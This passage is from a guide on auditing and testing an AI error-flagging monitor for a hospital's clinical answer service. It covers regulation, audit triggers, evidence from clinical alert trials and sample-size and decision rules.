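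The amendment also allows organisations to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias that could affect health and safety, subject to strict safeguards. This could permit some of the comparisons between patient groups described above. The amendment requires the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Organisations must already take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, which could include teaching clinicians what a missing flag means.

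In the United States, the first question is whether the software is a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its view of that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it still listed as final guidance in September 2026. Excluded software doesn't have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after sale, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The device rules therefore don't require anyone to log such a product's flags or monitor its errors.

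To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review and understand its recommendations, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains. A link to the dosing reference would help them do this, but a risk score alone would not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. This may also help a service that recommends one dose. Tools for patients and caregivers generally count as devices, according to the CITI Program, a training provider.

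US certification rules affect the health-record vendor more than the hospital. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers must supply detailed information, which officials call the AI "model card", about predictive tools, including AI, that come with certified software. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, from the federal office for health IT (ONC), proposes to remove the model-card requirements entirely. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that related risk-management requirements would also be removed. ONC still listed the rule as a proposal in August 2026. A hospital that depends on model-card information should make supplying it a term of the vendor's contract, so that the information keeps coming if the rule is adopted.

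### Audit schedule and triggers

The schedule below is a starting point for the service in the running example, and no law or study prescribes it. Auditing all 600 answers takes two reviewers about 100 hours in total, so a smaller hospital may have to spread the work over a quarter.

| When | What to do | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Send a planted error through the service and confirm that a flag appears | Software, which alerts the IT staff if the test fails |
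| Every week | Run the stored answers through the monitor, count flags by department and model version, and read the comments | The service's manager and a pharmacist |
| Every month for four months, then every quarter | Review 200 flagged and 400 unflagged answers, then compare them with what clinicians did | Two blinded reviewers, with a third for disagreements |
| Every quarter | Review 200 unflagged answers about one high-risk group, such as children | The same reviewers, with a specialist |
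| Before any change to the model, monitor, instructions or references | Repeat the local test with new answers and labels | The developer and clinical reviewers |
| Every year | Review the criteria, costs, contracts and legal duties | The clinical governance group |

Two of the triggers below are counts set to allow for chance. With 11 errors expected in 400 unflagged answers, 20 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one audit in 100. A trigger of 20 errors would catch a doubling of the error rate about seven times in ten. The flag budget set a minimum of one true flag in three. If the monitor just met that minimum, a sample of 200 flagged answers would contain 53 or fewer wrong answers in only about one audit in 40.

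Switching off the flag can be unsafe, because clinicians may keep trusting unchecked answers. If the monitor fails, the hospital should tell users at once and stop the service from giving doses and other high-risk answers until someone can check them. The hospital should name a person with the authority to do this at any hour.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The planted error gets no flag | Treat the monitor as down, tell users and stop high-risk answers |
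| The vendor changes the model without notice | Stop high-risk answers, run the monitor in silent mode and repeat the local test |
| An unflagged error seriously harms a patient | Report it, send all answers on that topic to a reviewer and look for similar errors in the log |
| 20 or more of 400 unflagged answers are wrong | Review another 400 within two weeks, and lower the threshold or narrow the service if the result holds |
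| 53 or fewer of 200 flagged answers are wrong | Raise the threshold, or turn flags on minor matters into marks that don't interrupt |
| Several comments describe the same fault | Correct the fault and check past answers that it could have affected |
| Clinicians replace more correct answers with wrong ones than they correct | Switch off the warning for that type of question, and withhold or refer those answers instead |

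## Test whether the flags improve care

An audit can show that the flags are often right and that clinicians correct many flagged answers, but not that the flags caused those corrections or that patients did better as a result.

An accurate flag is useless if it marks only the answers that clinicians were going to check anyway. Something similar happened with the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alert. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), it reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model had learned to detect clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis. A monitor on AI answers could likewise be best at flagging questions that doctors already know are hard.

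An accurate flag can also do harm, for example by delaying treatment while a doctor checks a dose that was right.

### From the flag to the patient

A flag helps only if the clinician sees it, checks the answer, changes the decision and makes the right change, and if that change matters to the patient. The table follows the 250 wrong answers that the monitor flags each month in the running example. The counts are invented, but they end at the 125 corrections assumed earlier.

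| Link | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flag seen | Share of flags that appeared on screen before the clinician acted | 225 of 250 |
| Answer checked | Share of seen flags after which the clinician opened a reference or called a pharmacist | 158 of 225 |
| Decision changed | Share of checked answers that the clinician did not use | 134 of 158 |
| Change correct | Share of changed decisions that blinded reviewers judge right | 125 of 134 |
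| Patient better off | Harm and treatment delay, compared with similar patients whose clinicians saw no flag | Needs a comparison group |

No step loses more than 30% of the answers that reach it, yet half of the errors go uncorrected. Not all 125 corrections are due to the flags, either. If clinicians would have caught 50 of the 250 errors (20%) without flags, the flags added 75 corrections. Measuring how many they would have caught requires a comparison with similar answers shown without flags.

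The hospital should follow the 475 flagged correct answers in the same way, recording how long each patient waited for treatment and whether the final decision was worse than the AI's answer.

### A hard stop that worked too well

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that blocked orders for the two drugs together unless the clinician confirmed through a deliberately inconvenient procedure that the patient needed both. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that the team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

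Clinicians gave up the order, defined as not repeating it within ten minutes, after 57.2% of alerts in the first group and 13.5% in the second. After six months, the university's ethics board halted the trial because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None came to harm. The board had first rejected the trial because it thought the alert was so obviously better that denying it to the comparison group would be unethical.

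The main measure stopped at the third link, so it counted a cancelled order as a success even if the patient needed both drugs. A doctor whose AI answer is withheld can still prescribe, so any delay in treatment would probably be shorter. But a test that counts only changed decisions would also miss that delay.

### An alert followed by more deaths in two hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that hospital staff often overlook. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomly assigned 6,030 adults with the condition at six US hospitals to usual care or a pop-up alert. The pop-up told clinicians about the injury when they opened the patient's record. The software also logged alerts for the usual-care patients but didn't show them to clinicians.

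The pop-up alert changed what clinicians did slightly. They recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients with the alert and 63% without it, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% with it and 34.8% without it. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, so there was no sign of benefit overall.

The results differed between hospitals.

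| Hospitals | Deaths with alert | Deaths with usual care | Relative risk of death with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching (765 patients) | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (plausible range 1.22 to 2.72) |
| Four teaching (5,265 patients) | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (plausible range 0.74 to 1.06) |

Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but they divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data, which makes a chance finding more likely. Adjusting for how ill the patients were lowered the relative risk at the non-teaching hospitals to 1.58. Chance is still not a convincing explanation, because the usual-care death rate there matched the rate from two years before the trial, so deaths in the comparison group were not unusually low.

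The researchers looked for a cause in fluids, medicines, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts, and found none. They suggest that the pop-up may have distracted clinicians from more important care or led them to act unnecessarily. A flag on an AI answer could have either effect, although it at least concerns a question the doctor has just asked.

The trial's safety checks were poorly suited to catching the problem because the formal interim analysis took place before the two non-teaching hospitals joined, and the safety board did not analyze the hospitals separately.

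Harm of this kind seems uncommon. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies, and most of those that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit. Besides Strom's trial, it singles out one alert intended to shorten preventive antibiotic courses around heart surgery. Wound infections rose after the alert was introduced.

### Why the comparison group matters

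Non-randomised studies of alerts tend to report better results than randomised trials. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024) counts ten non-randomised studies of kidney-injury alerts, seven of which reported better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possible harm. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found that alerts were linked to less worsening of the injury but not to fewer deaths.

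A large study at several hospitals linked TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins, to fewer deaths from sepsis and faster antibiotics, but it did not randomise patients. It compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed promptly with patients whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster when the signs of sepsis were clear or the ward was well staffed, and those patients might have done better even without an alert. Statistical adjustment can account for recorded differences between patients, but not for a nurse's unrecorded impression that a patient looked unwell.

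*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) has the same weakness. Within 24 hours of a high-risk alert, staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of 2,906 patients. Of these, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest. Unless the researchers excluded such cases, a patient whose heart stopped two hours after the alert, before anyone had responded, would fall into the second group, and that alone could make a prompt response look protective.

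The strongest recent evidence for alerts comes from a trial of CONCERN, a system that estimates a patient's risk of deterioration from patterns in nurses' notes and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomised 74 hospital units and analysed 60,893 admissions in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025, according to UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

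The preprint's analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so it left out patients who died in intensive care after an unexpected transfer there. Unexpected transfers were 25% more likely with the icon. Some of the fall in deaths could therefore be due to more deaths going uncounted, though earlier transfers may also have saved lives.

Results since then are mixed. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study in which AI alerts that automatically called an emergency team were associated with fewer deaths. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a passive risk display, with no required response, did not improve outcomes. CONCERN's icon did not interrupt anyone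 either, so interruption can't fully explain the difference in results.

### Start in silent mode

The hospital can run the monitor in silent mode, with its flags hidden, to check its flag budget and count how many of the marked errors clinicians already correct on their own. That count is the baseline for every later comparison.

*The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) shows that a live test can reveal problems missed in development. Their model, which predicts a kidney blockage in infants, had an AUROC of 0.90 in development but 0.50 in silent mode, no better than guessing. The children's ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After repairs, the model had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

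Hidden flags rarely affect care in silent mode, but they can, for example if a reviewer who sees one warns the doctor. Warning the doctor may be right, but the hospital should log it and analyse that answer separately. Hospitals have little official guidance on running silent-mode tests. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found wide variation in methods and no clear guidelines.

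### Show flags at random

The hospital next has to show some flags and hide others to learn how clinicians respond. Whenever a score passes the threshold, the software randomly shows or hides the flag and logs which it did. Reviewers who don't know which flags appeared then judge the answers, and the hospital compares how often clinicians used wrong answers when the flag was shown and when it was hidden.

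This isolates the effect of the flag, because the same clinicians ask both sets of questions. It works best if the software randomises by patient and topic, so that a repeated question stays in the same trial arm. Contamination arises when doctors learn from the flags they see. A doctor who discovers that the AI handles dialysis badly will check the next dialysis answer even without a flag, which makes the flags look less useful than they are.

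Hiding flags also raises the error rate among answers without a visible flag. If half of the flags are hidden, 3.9% of these answers are wrong, compared with 2.7% in normal use. Users need to know this. Because a missing flag is less reassuring than in normal use, the design can't measure whether the monitor makes clinicians careless about unflagged answers.

### Randomise by clinician or by ward

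The hospital can measure that carelessness by choosing at random which clinicians see flags, then comparing all the answers from both groups, flagged or not. Statisticians call this cluster randomisation, because each clinician contributes a cluster of answers.

Clinicians talk to each other and share patients. In the kidney trial, the alerts for a typical patient reached seven clinicians. If the doctor with flags corrects a child's meropenem dose, the doctor without them takes over the corrected order on the next shift. The Kenyan trial had a similar problem because officers from both groups worked in the same clinics.

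Randomising whole wards reduces this mixing but doesn't end it. In the CONCERN trial, patients moved between units, so the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. Wilson and colleagues enlarged their trial by 20% to allow for contamination, but acknowledge that extra patients don't remove the bias towards finding no effect.

### Introduce the flags in stages

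If the hospital can't train every department at once, it can start them in random order, a month or two apart. This is called a stepped-wedge trial. Each department serves as a comparison until it starts, and all of them eventually get the flags. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, plan to test AI alerts this way.

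Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) warn in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that other changes at the same time can distort a simple before-and-after comparison. A staged rollout in random order allows for this by comparing departments within the same month. The results can still be skewed if the vendor updates the model halfway through, because most of the answers with flags will then come from the new version. They can also be skewed if staff move from an early department to a later one and take their new habits with them.

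### When hiding a flag is acceptable

Silent mode doesn't change care, so approval is usually simple. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes a project in which British hospital governance teams approved a silent test as a service evaluation. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* (2026), such studies are likely to qualify for faster ethics review in the United States.

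Randomised display is harder to approve, because asking patients for consent would tell the comparison group what it is not meant to know. In The BMJ's *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (2021), Wilson lists three conditions for waiving consent: the study must not infringe patients' rights or welfare, must be unworkable if consent is required, and must carry no more than minimal risk. His team had assumed that an alert met the third condition if it only repeated information already in the record, but after the deaths in the non-teaching hospitals he was no longer sure. He adds that it would be odd if a hospital could use an alert with no real oversight but could not study it rigorously.

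Hiding an error flag is harder to defend than hiding a kidney alert. The kidney alert repeated a laboratory result that any clinician could look up, but a doctor may have no other sign that an AI answer is wrong, and the hospital's own service produced that answer. Hiding some flags during a test is reasonable as long as nobody knows whether showing them helps, clinicians know that some are hidden, and an independent board can stop the test.

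Withholding a flag from a control group is not reasonable when a reference has confirmed the error, such as a tenfold overdose. For serious topics, the hospital can instead compare two forms of protection, as Strom's team did, by sending the flag to the doctor in one group and to a pharmacist in the other.

### How many answers the test needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

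n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with flags. Suppose clinicians use 2.5% of all answers although they are wrong, and the hospital hopes that flags will cut this to 1.5%. Then n = 7.85 × (0.0244 + 0.0148) / 0.0001, or about 3,100 per group.

The other rows of the table use the same formula. They assume that 4% of uncorrected errors cause serious harm, and that 2% of patients suffer serious harm for unrelated reasons.

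| What the test counts | Without flags | With flags | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged wrong answers that clinicians use | 80% | 50% | About 40 flagged wrong answers |
| All wrong answers that clinicians use | 2.5% | 1.5% | 3,100 answers |
| Serious harm that reviewers trace to an answer | 0.10% | 0.06% | 78,000 answers |
| Serious harm from any cause | 2.10% | 2.06% | 2 million answers |

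Almost any hospital could run the test in the first row. One flag in three is right, so collecting 80 flagged wrong answers requires about 230 flags, which would take ten days in the running example and 39 hours of review. The test in the last row would take the same service more than 30 years. CONCERN could detect a difference in deaths because its alert was about patients at risk of dying, and the deaths it counted fell by two-fifths.

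Clustering by clinician raises these numbers. Some clinicians check everything and others very little, so the hospital learns less from 100 answers from one person than from one answer each from 100 people. If each clinician contributes m answers, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same clinician, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many answers. With ρ = 0.01, the 100 clinicians in the running example would have to contribute about 158 answers each, which would take seven weeks. With ρ = 0.02, 100 clinicians could not provide enough information however long the test ran.

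Reviewing all 15,800 answers twice would take about 2,600 hours. A hospital should probably run the random-display test on its own, then join other hospitals for a test by clinician or ward. Neither test is likely to show whether patients live longer, so the hospital will have to infer that from the number and severity of the errors corrected.

### Fix the rules before the results arrive

The hospital should first decide the smallest benefit that would justify using the flags. In the running example, checking 725 flags takes 60 hours a month. If an uncorrected error is as bad as losing 100 minutes of staff time, the flags must lead to at least 36 additional corrections a month to make up for the checking time. That would lower the rate of uncorrected errors by 0.36 percentage points. If a typical error is more serious, fewer corrections are enough.

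A test with 3,100 independent answers per group measures the fall to within about 0.7 points. It would often miss a benefit of 0.36 points, so the rules also have to cover an unclear result. The rules below are judgement calls, except for the harm limit, which comes from the kidney trial.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected errors fall, and the whole plausible range is on the side of benefit | Keep the flag |
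| Clinicians miss or ignore most flags | Change the display or the training, and repeat the random-display test |
| Clinicians correct most flagged errors even when the flag is hidden | Stop interrupting them on those questions |
| The result is unclear | Extend the test once, then withdraw the flag unless the benefit is clear |
| Serious uncorrected errors or deaths are higher with flags, with a P value of 0.005 or less, overall or in any one department | Withdraw the flag there at once |
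| A flag delays treatment that a patient urgently needed | Pause that type of flag and investigate within a day |

A P value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the flags had no effect. At the kidney trial's non-teaching hospitals, the P value for deaths was 0.003, which is why the fifth rule applies to each department separately. The board should apply the rule at several planned points, including one after the last department has joined. Checking many departments repeatedly will produce some false alarms, but withdrawing a flag unnecessarily for a few weeks usually does less harm than leaving a harmful one in place.

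*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found little direct evidence of how organisations retire clinical AI in practice. The hospital should name the person who will switch off the flag. It should also tell every user on the day this happens, because some will have taken the absence of a flag to mean an answer was approved. The monitor can keep running in silent mode, and answers on high-risk topics should still go to a reviewer.
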